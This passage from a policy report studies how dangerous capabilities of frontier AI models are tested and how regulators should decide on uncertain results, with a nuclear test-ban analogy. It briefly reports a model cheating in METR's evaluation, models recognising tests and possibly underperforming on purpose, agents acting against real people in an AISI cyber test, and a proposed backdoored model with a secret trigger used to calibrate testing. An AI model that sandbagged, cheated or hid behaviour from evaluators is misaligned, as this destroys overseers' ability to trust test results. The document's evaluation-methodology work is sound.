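A successful test result can also overstate what a model can do. Neither range had active defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms did not count against the model. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber tests include active defenders.

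AISI's latest range, "Zero Energy", is harder, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

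These results seem to conflict with Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not observe successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Both findings can be right, because the targets differed. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff. AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. However, AISI considers its results a minimum, since a larger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

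Simulations like these suit thresholds that describe a whole operation, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks on hardened systems. But that threshold does not define "hardened". A rule that relies on a simulated network should specify which defences the network must have and whether anyone is monitoring it.

### Expert probing

A developer can ask specialists to work with a model for days or weeks and look for dangerous abilities, instead of setting it fixed tasks. A virologist might ask for help with a failed experiment, check the answer and follow up on anything surprising. This can reveal abilities that no existing test covers. The Forum's example is a model that can help with laboratory work in a new way but scores no better on general tests.

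When experts probe a model, one clear demonstration is enough to show that it has an ability. If they find nothing, the result depends on who they were, how much time they had and how well they understood the model, and a second group could well reach a different conclusion. Expert probing therefore suits thresholds written in words, such as "meaningful" help with a weapon, and is a good way to decide what a more formal test should measure. It is poorly suited to numerical thresholds, such as those that depend on whether a model completes 15 tasks or 16.

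### Trials of human uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated alternative. Measuring it requires two groups of people, and random assignment is the most reliable way to form them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

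The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless virus for five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

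The main measure was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with AI models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate harm, no effect and more than a doubling. People with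 AI models also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the benefit was real but modest.

How a rule words its limit affects what this trial can settle. A rough calculation from the main result gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between the groups. The whole interval is below the 10-point gain in the invented biological limit. But the trial can't settle whether AI made people "twice as likely to succeed", because the researchers' interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference in points is small partly because the work was hard. When only 6.6% of people succeed without AI, doubling that rate adds only 6.6 points. A tester who wants an informative result needs tasks that a fair share of the comparison group can finish.

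The trial may have understated what the models could do for a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI models never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial made the work easier than it would be for a criminal, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, the equipment and the materials.

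A trial like this is the most direct test of a limit on uplift, but it takes too long to run for every new model. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and developers had released stronger models by then. The Forum suggests running such trials from time to time to assess the general level of risk, and applying the results to models of similar ability.

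### Surveys of expert judgement

In a survey, specialists and forecasters look at the test results and estimate, for example, how much a model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack. Limits on expected harm depend on estimates like this. A survey costs much less than a laboratory trial, but it doesn't measure the model.

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people with only the internet would finish the central tasks, and 27% of those with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They thought the work was easier than it was, and they expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it had no visible effect. This is a single case, but Hong and colleagues cite other research in which forecasters also tended to overestimate effects.

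Experts can also underestimate models. According to The Jakarta Post, the speed at which models solved Zero Energy surprised AISI. A regulator could at least ask experts for ranges as well as single figures, and record how often the actual result falls within those ranges.

### How elicitation can decide the result

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. In the invented case, model M solves 11 of rule R's 80 tasks when testers only describe each task and let it work. With better tools, such as a program for inspecting other programs and a file for notes, M solves 18. R requires a licence for any model that solves more than 15, so only the second result would mean that M needs one. R doesn't mention tools, so M's developer could honestly report the 11. Testers would need statistics to judge whether 18 is far enough above 15 to rule out luck.

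A difference of this kind appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two versions of the software that connects a model to the games. The standard version let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write down. The other used OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

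The two scores also came from different reasoning settings. With both at the highest setting, the results were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the software accounts for nearly all of the gap. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features. The run with the better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests support its explanation. Some journalists then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including at The Next Web, which acknowledged this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard software, so the fair comparison was with Astra's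 62.7%.

The standard software allows a fair comparison between companies. A test against a safety limit should have OpenAI's features switched on, because the limit should reflect what an attacker could achieve, and anyone who pays for access to OpenAI's models can use those features.

A model's score can also depend on how many tokens it may process. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, averaged over six models. On a set of programming tasks that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. On capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure their full ability. Newer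 models generally achieved more with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what new models can do.

In the same study, repeated tries at a set of expert-level questions added 25 points to a model's score when it was told its answers were wrong, and 9 points when it wasn't. A rule should allow this feedback if a real attacker would have it. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once whether a password worked, but someone growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake.

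### A protocol for rule R

A tester who can change the conditions after seeing a score can often get the preferred answer. A developer might stop at 11 tasks, and a hostile regulator might keep adding tools until the score passes 15. The tester should therefore write down the conditions first. The fuller version of R's clause already settles the number of attempts, the time limit and the removal of refusals. The tester would still have to fix these points:

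1. **Model.** The version that the developer plans to release.
2. **Tools.** A published list of the security software, a place to keep notes, and any features that the developer sells to customers.
3. **Budget.** Up to 50 million tokens for each attempt, with extra scores at 5 and 15 million tokens to show whether the model is still improving.
4. **Starting point.** A fresh copy of the target for each attempt.
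5. **Scoring.** A task counts if the model fully solves it at least once. Two people read the record of each success, and the report gives the score with and without successes that relied on a loophole in the test.
6. **Effort.** A log of the staff, hours, prompts and money that went into preparing the model.
7. **Second team.** A separate team has two weeks to find a better set-up, and R uses the better of the two.

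The fresh copies in step 4 prevent one attempt from helping the next. In its own tests, RAND saw a model save time and money by using the progress that a different model had made on the same target.

The second team should develop its set-up on practice tasks and run the 80 sealed tasks only once. If it could run them repeatedly and report its best score, luck alone would push the result up, and the team might also adjust its tools to those tasks. The first team's log matters because a score of 11 after an afternoon's work is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after a month.

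This testing can be inexpensive compared with building the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, ten attempts at each of R's 80 tasks would cost about $134,000. Renting the 20,000 chips that could train M in 98 days would cost tens of millions of dollars.

Developers also shouldn't rely on a test result indefinitely. The Forum notes that people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release, and it suggests that developers allow for this by including a margin or setting a deadline for retesting.

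### How tests go wrong

If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. The usual sign is that it does much better on published tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but when an outsider tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer could keep a copy. A regulator therefore needs a supply of new tasks or an agreement that the developer won't keep the tasks used in testing.

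**Faulty questions.** A task may have a wrong answer key or software that doesn't work. If every strong model fails a task that looks easy, a specialist should try to solve it. A few bad tasks can change the result under R, which allows a release without a licence only if the model scores below 20%. Suppose 5 of the 80 tasks are impossible. A model that solves 15 tasks scores 18.75% on the full set and doesn't need a licence, but it scores 20% on the 75 tasks that work and would need one.

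**Tests that have become too easy.** Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can no longer distinguish between them. AISI had only six cyber tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks, partly to keep the results measurable, and says this understates what the models can do. Epoch AI found that tests on which models scored close to the maximum had hidden a large difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such a test can still show that a model is over a low limit, but not whether it has reached a higher one.

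**Results that depend on access.** Epoch AI also found that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. AISI had tested a later and much stronger version. Safety precautions can also limit what a model has access to during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI had given them that access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet use. These controls make the tests safer, but the tests may reveal less of what a model could do with the open internet.

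**Models that recognise a test.** A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell. Shown one record of a test and one of ordinary use, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The study did not measure whether models that recognise a test underperform on purpose. The models it studied are now old, but there is evidence from newer ones. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave. Testers can look for differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary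 use. If they find one, a low score is less reassuring, but a high score obtained honestly is still good evidence of ability.

### What outside evaluators can see

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the finished model and to a version without safeguards, and it could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and gave METR a guide to setting up the company's own tools. This is much more than an ordinary customer gets, and without the reasoning METR might have missed some of the cheating.

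METR still ran the model through OpenAI's computers and learned about incidents inside the company from OpenAI. It warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, and that an evaluator could check this only with deep access to a developer's internal systems. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also reviewed the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information, and METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

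Developers can also stop giving outside testers access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least OpenAI did not withhold everything. If rule R relied on outside testers, it would have to require the developer to provide the model, a version without refusals and enough computing time to complete the protocol. Otherwise a developer that expected a bad score could decline the test.

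## Deciding from uncertain test results

The invented model M solves 11 of rule R's 80 cyber tasks with basic instructions and 18 with better tools. R's limit is 15, so only the second score is over it. The 80 tasks are a sample of the hacking jobs a criminal might give a model, and another 80 of the same difficulty would have produced somewhat different scores. If R is meant to limit a model's ability at such jobs in general, the regulator has to estimate M's true success rate, which is the share of all such tasks M would solve.

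### Above the line, below it, or neither

A test can show that a model is above a capability threshold, show that it is below, or be inconclusive. An inconclusive result is easy to mistake for one showing that the model is below the threshold, especially when a developer hopes it is.

A confidence interval helps to keep these findings apart. It is a range of true success rates that fit the score reasonably well, and a sound method for calculating 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For a share of solved tasks, statisticians often use Wilson's formula:

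interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the whole interval lies below R's 20% line, the test rules out, at that confidence level, that the model is over the line.

| Tasks solved out of 80 | Share | 95% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0% | 5.2% to 18.5% | Below |
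| 9 | 11.3% | 6.0% to 20.02% | Neither, by a hair |
| 11 | 13.8% | 7.9% to 23.0% | Neither |
| 18 | 22.5% | 14.7% to 32.8% | Neither |
| 23 | 28.8% | 19.99% to 39.5% | Neither, by a hair |
| 24 | 30.0% | 21.1% to 40.8% | Above |

Neither of M's scores shows whether it has crossed the line, and no other score from 9 to 23 would either. To be clearly below the line, M could solve at most 8 or 9 tasks, depending on the method. Wilson's interval sets the limit at 8. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would solve 9 or fewer only 2.9% of the time, so a regulator who accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing such a model could allow 9. R should therefore state the method as well as the confidence level.

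More tasks would narrow the interval. If M solved 44 of 320 tasks, the same share as 11 of 80, the interval would run from 10.4% to 18.0% and M would be clearly below the line. But somebody would have to write 240 more expert tasks and keep them secret.

A developer could also exploit chance by testing many versions of a model and submitting the one that scores lowest. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has about a 1.3% chance of solving 8 or fewer tasks. If the developer tests 20 slightly different versions, each on new tasks, the chance that at least one scores that low is about 23%. The regulator should therefore count every official attempt.

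The interval covers only chance variation in the sample. It doesn't allow for weak elicitation, which lowers every score. If testers gave M 320 tasks with only basic instructions, they might get a narrow interval around 14% while an attacker with better tools succeeded 22% of the time. Adding tasks doesn't reduce this systematic error, or bias, so a test report needs a separate judgement of how much ability the testers may have missed.

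### The cost of each kind of mistake

A regulator who hasn't shown whether model M is over or under the threshold still has to decide whether it needs a licence. If the regulator wrongly treats a model as over the threshold, which is a false alarm, the developer and honest users lose time and money. A missed crossing, where a model is wrongly treated as under the threshold, exposes the public to more risk.

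Let q be the probability that the model is over the line, F the cost of a false alarm and X the cost of a missed crossing. Treating the model as over the line has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model is under. Treating it as under has an expected cost of q × X. The regulator should therefore treat the line as crossed when

q > F / (F + X)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for the probability that the threshold has been crossed is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%.

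The regulator needs a probability to use this rule, and a confidence interval doesn't directly provide one. A simple way to get one is to treat every true success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test and then update on the score. This gives about a 9% probability that M is over the capability threshold if it solves 11 tasks, 15% if it solves 12 and 74% if it solves 18. With a cut-off of 10%, M would need a licence if it solved 12 tasks but not if it solved 11.

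The same calculation with a cut-off of 50% gives a limit of 15 tasks, so R's limit is right if a false alarm is as bad as a missed crossing. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad, the limit should be 11.

These probabilities still assume that the testers drew out M's full ability, and a fairly modest doubt about that can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the regulator sees only the score of 11 and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that better tools would have raised it to 18. The probability that M is over the line is then 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 74%, or about 22%, so M needs a licence.

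X is the extra harm that the regulator expects from wrongly clearing a model, and most models that are over a line will never contribute to a catastrophe. The rule can therefore still clear some models even if a catastrophe would be extremely costly. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and wrongly clearing M raises its probability by 1 in 10,000. X is then $100 million, and if a false alarm costs $10 million, the cut-off is about 9%. If wrongly clearing M instead raises the probability by 1 in 100, X is $10 billion and the cut-off is 0.1%, so M would have to solve 5 tasks or fewer to be cleared.

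The rule's weakness is that nobody knows these figures well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from asking experts. A regulator could still publish the ratio it uses, so that developers and the public could argue about whether a missed crossing is nine times worse instead of about each model's score.

### Who has to prove what

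Most laws set a burden of proof instead of stating how much worse one mistake is than the other, but the effect is similar. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider convicting an innocent person much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten to one, which gives a cut-off of 10/11, or about 91%, in the formula above. Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, which corresponds to a cut-off of 50% and treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

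R could let a developer release a model without a licence only after showing with 95% confidence that it is below the line. M would then need a licence whether it scored 11 or 18. If R instead allowed release unless the regulator showed with the same confidence that the model was above the line, M could be released without a licence at either score. Both rules set the line at 20%, but the limit in practice would be 8 tasks under the first and 23 under the second.

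The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. If the regulator has to prove that a model is above the line, the developer benefits from a small test with a vague result. If the developer has to prove that the model is below it, the developer has a reason to pay for more tasks. It still has little reason to look hard for hidden ability, so the rule would have to require that separately. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold, which is a reason to put the burden on the company.

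Proving that a model can't do something is expensive, and a small developer may not be able to afford it even for a harmless model. The EU's computing threshold of 10^25 FLOP partly avoids this problem. Only providers whose models exceed it have to argue that their models lack high-impact capabilities, and they can usually afford to do so.

### Safety margins

A regulator may measure a model correctly and still act too late, because developers keep improving their models between tests. The growth that nobody sees is

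growth factor = 2^(time between tests / doubling time)

If ability doubles every four months and testers measure it every six, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. This calculation applies only to measures that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon, and not to a success rate, which can't exceed 100%.

Suppose a regulator fears models with a time horizon of 40 hours, and tests are six months apart. If time horizons can grow 2.8-fold between tests, the threshold should be 40/2.8, or about 14 hours, so that a model just below it at one test doesn't exceed 40 hours before the next. If safeguards take another three months to build, time horizons can grow 4.8-fold over the full nine months, and the threshold should be about 8 hours. With tests every two months and safeguards ready in advance, it could be about 28 hours.

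The regulator also needs to allow for measurement error. If a measured horizon can be too low by a factor of two, the 14-hour line should fall to 7 hours. But with such a wide margin, a developer whose model has a horizon of 8 hours would face duties meant for models five times as capable. More frequent and more accurate tests are therefore worth money to developers as well as to the public.

This calculation assumes steady growth. A developer might suddenly improve a model by changing how the model is trained, so it makes sense to require a new test after any large change as well as on fixed dates.

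### The 150-kiloton treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over whether uncertain measurements showed a breach of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty, which they signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons.

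It was easy to detect a Soviet nuclear explosion near the treaty's yield limit and tell it apart from an earthquake, but estimating its yield was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*.

#### From a signal to a yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and American analysts measured these at stations thousands of kilometres away. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, describes the calculation. For the fastest waves, called P waves, analysts first calculated a magnitude:

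magnitude = log(A/T) + B

A is the height of the wave, T is the time one cycle takes, and B corrects for distance. Analysts averaged the result over many stations, then converted the average into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada and some French ones.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produced a bigger signal in Kazakhstan. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

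- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

A signal of magnitude 6.1 means about 158 kilotons by the Semipalatinsk formula and about 491 by the Nevada one. The Soviet Union would have been close to the limit by the first formula and at more than three times the limit by the second.

American officials therefore subtracted a correction from the Soviet magnitudes before using a Nevada formula. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives such a formula for large explosions, and the table shows it applied to a signal of magnitude 6.1.

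| Correction subtracted | Whose figure | Estimated yield, kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula unchanged | 473 |
| 0.2 | US government in 1977, according to Evernden and Marsh | 266 |
| 0.35 | Used in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment cites | 173 |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | 130 |

#### The charges of Soviet violations

The Reagan administration found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* agreed. It criticized the Carter administration for introducing a correction in 1977 instead of challenging the Soviet Union, and said that tests of about 300 kilotons then counted as compliant. It added that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit.

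Evernden and Marsh argued that the 1977 correction was justified but too small. They supported a larger one with evidence that didn't depend on P waves from explosions. Surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock, gave much lower yields, and the travel times of P waves from other events also pointed to a correction of about 0.45.

Even so, they calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the largest Soviet tests since 1978, though they thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess. According to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes put the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 close to 150 kilotons, while those who alleged cheating claimed 260 to 800.

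The accusers also pointed out that Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan became larger about two years after the treaty. The later tests must have exceeded the limit if the earlier ones had reached it, but the Soviet Union may have started below the limit or moved its large tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya.

The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole pattern of tests instead of single tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Chance would produce this result if both countries tested up to the limit, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should have estimates slightly above it. The office concluded that the evidence was consistent with Soviet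 compliance.

Random error is unlikely to hide repeated cheating. Officials often described their estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, which means that in 95 of 100 cases the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. At that level of error, a single 200-kiloton test would be estimated at below 150 kilotons about 21% of the time, but five such tests would all be estimated below 150 only about 0.04% of the time. A bias is more serious because it shifts every estimate the same way. Analysts could reduce the random error by combining several kinds of seismic wave, but this couldn't correct a wrong assumption about the rock.

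#### The experiment of 1988

To correct the bias, each country had to measure the yield of an explosion at the other's site without relying on distant seismic stations. In 1988 each measured one from close by, in a Joint Verification Experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Detonated at Nevada Site* reported that seven Soviet scientists were staying at the American site that May to prepare.

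The American method used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable and shortened the part that still carried a signal. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so engineers could estimate the yield from how quickly the cable shortened and from the properties of the nearby rock. They didn't need to know about the deep rock between Kazakhstan and a distant station.

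*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) used seismic waves to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion of September 14, 1988, at 113 kilotons. By the Khalturin formulas, an explosion of that size at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.0. Using the Nevada formula without a correction would have given a yield of about 360 kilotons, and a test well within the limit would have looked like a violation.

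Van der Vink and Paine say the negotiations around the experiment changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. They also argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring to defend continued testing. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. Its means of verification include close-in yield measurements, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association.

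The two governments also agreed on how to handle small mistakes. Bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 145 kilotons might reach 155. Under an understanding quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but either side could ask for consultations. This dealt with errors in predicting yields but didn't help with the much larger dispute over measuring them.

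An AI regulator could copy the experiment to find out how much ability testers usually miss. It could train a model that hacks well only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, then ask several teams to measure its hacking ability without telling them the phrase. If the teams typically found only half of what the model could do, the regulator could use that result to correct other tests. The correction would be rough, because a model trained to hide an ability may differ from one whose testers lack good tools, just as Kazakhstan differed from Nevada.

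### How developers have decided

AI companies have often had to classify a model without conclusive evidence. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user, as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI described the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

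In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, and in September it rated the model Critical. The outside evidence was less clear, because Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the rating, since a model can also reach the Critical level by carrying out novel attacks when given a broad goal. But a company that wanted a lower rating could have cited Irregular's result to justify it.

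Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This could mean that the company had shown the model was below the threshold, or only that it had not shown the model was above it. Either is hard to show. The 2025 version of this threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes, and nobody can recruit enough of those for a trial. The company has to rely on expert judgement and simpler tests, so whether it requires proof that a model is below the threshold or proof that it is above probably matters more than any test score.

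OpenAI assigns these classifications itself and benefits from a lower one. A precautionary rating is some evidence of good faith, because OpenAI accepted stricter safeguards that its own framework might not have required. However, a company can accept such a rating more easily when it has already built the safeguards.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

The argument for acting when tests cannot rule out a crossing is strongest when a missed crossing could do permanent harm and a false alarm leads to safeguards that the company can later relax. It is much easier to loosen a filter than to recall a stolen model. Capability tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do.

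But a small test can rule out very little. A model with a true success rate of 12%, well under R's line, would solve more than 8 of the 80 tasks about 63% of the time and so would not be cleared. If most such models are classed as dangerous, the classification is less useful for identifying the ones that are. Biologists and security staff also lose help with legitimate work when filters are stricter than necessary.

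A precautionary rating can also hide when a model crosses the threshold. If a company rates five models in a row High "as a precaution", the public may not learn which of them first gave a novice serious help. The company could fix this by publishing, alongside each rating, its probability that the model is over the threshold. A rise from 15% to 80% would then be visible even if the rating stayed the same.

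The amount of proof required should depend on the consequences of the decision. If a test cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, that is a good enough reason to add safeguards, limit access or run a larger test, since each is a fairly small burden and easy to reverse, but a poor reason to fine a developer or accuse a government of breaking a treaty. For M, a regulator could treat any score from 9 to 23 as grounds for temporary safeguards and a second test with 240 new tasks. If M again solved about 14% of them with good tools, the regulator could lift the safeguards.

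## When a permitted model was made from prohibited inputs

Suppose the second test shows that the invented model M is within rule R's limits on both computation, at 6.8×10^25 FLOP, and cyber task score. M was trained on outputs from T, whose own training took 3×10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that M's developer bought those outputs, and that T's developer broke R, which governs only release, by selling access to T without a licence. The regulator then has to decide whether that breach affects M.

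### Three rules applied to M

A rule could judge the finished model alone, count everything that went into it, or count only the inputs that contributed substantially. The table shows how M's total changes as the regulator counts more of its history.

| What the regulator counts | M's total, FLOP | Against R's ceiling of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| M's own training | 6.8×10^25 | Below |
| Also the generation of T's outputs | 7.8×10^25 | Below |
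| Also T's training | 3.78×10^26 | Almost four times over |

M passes if the regulator judges it alone, but if the regulator counts everything that went into it, M fails, and so does any model that later learns from M. T may have had a teacher too, and the web now contains much text written by older models. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, leading models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier, so a rule that counted everything would raise the total of nearly every leading model.

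A rule about substantial contributions must specify how to measure a contribution and the minimum share that counts as substantial. If T's training is excluded, generating T's outputs accounts for 13% of a total of 7.8×10^25 FLOP. If T's training is included, T accounts for 82% of 3.78×10^26 FLOP. With a minimum share of one third, T's contribution would be substantial only if its training were included.

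The regulator could instead divide T's training compute among all the models that learned from T. With 14 students, each would be assigned about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and M's total would be 9.9×10^25, just under the ceiling. With 13 students, it would be just over. M's legal status would then depend on how many other models had learned from T, and T's customers would benefit from each new student.

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large experimental study, suggests that the fair figure for M lies between its own 6.8×10^25 FLOP and the full 3.78×10^26 FLOP. It found that when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, so M is probably more capable than the lower figure would suggest. But when a developer also has to train the teacher, and wants only one student, ordinary training generally works better, so M is probably less capable than a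 model trained in the ordinary way with the full amount.

The most direct measure would be how much T's outputs added to M's ability. M's developer could train a second version of M without those outputs and compare the scores, but that would cost about as much as training M did. Comparing two small models, one trained with T's outputs and one without, would be cheaper but less reliable.

### What AI laws count

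According to AGORA's copy of the statute, SB 53 counts compute used for modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total. If M's developer had started from T's weights and trained them a little further, T's 3×10^26 FLOP would probably count, and the result would be a frontier model. But M started from fresh weights, T contributed only its outputs to M's training, and the definition doesn't mention distillation. On a plain reading, M's total in California is 6.8×10^25 FLOP and M is not a frontier model. On that reading, a developer can stay under the threshold by training a new model on T's outputs instead of starting from T's weights.

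One version of the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered any model made by using at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. That clause did not mention distillation either.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) initially covered a model made by distilling a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. The frontier model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate both costs from average cloud prices.

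At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, T would have cost over $400 million and M about $94 million, so M would have been a frontier model. At that price, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered models with less than 4% of the main threshold's computation.

M's developer might have avoided the bill's duties in two ways. It could have argued that M was much weaker than T and so fell outside the bill's definition of distillation, which was training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. The duties also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that had trained only M, for $94 million, would have had no duties, but it would have been covered if the price had been $2.20 per chip-hour.

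The bill also gave T's developer some responsibility for T's students. The developer had to describe in its safety protocol how it would test whether someone could use T to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This duty fell on the company that knew most about T, and it applied before any student existed.

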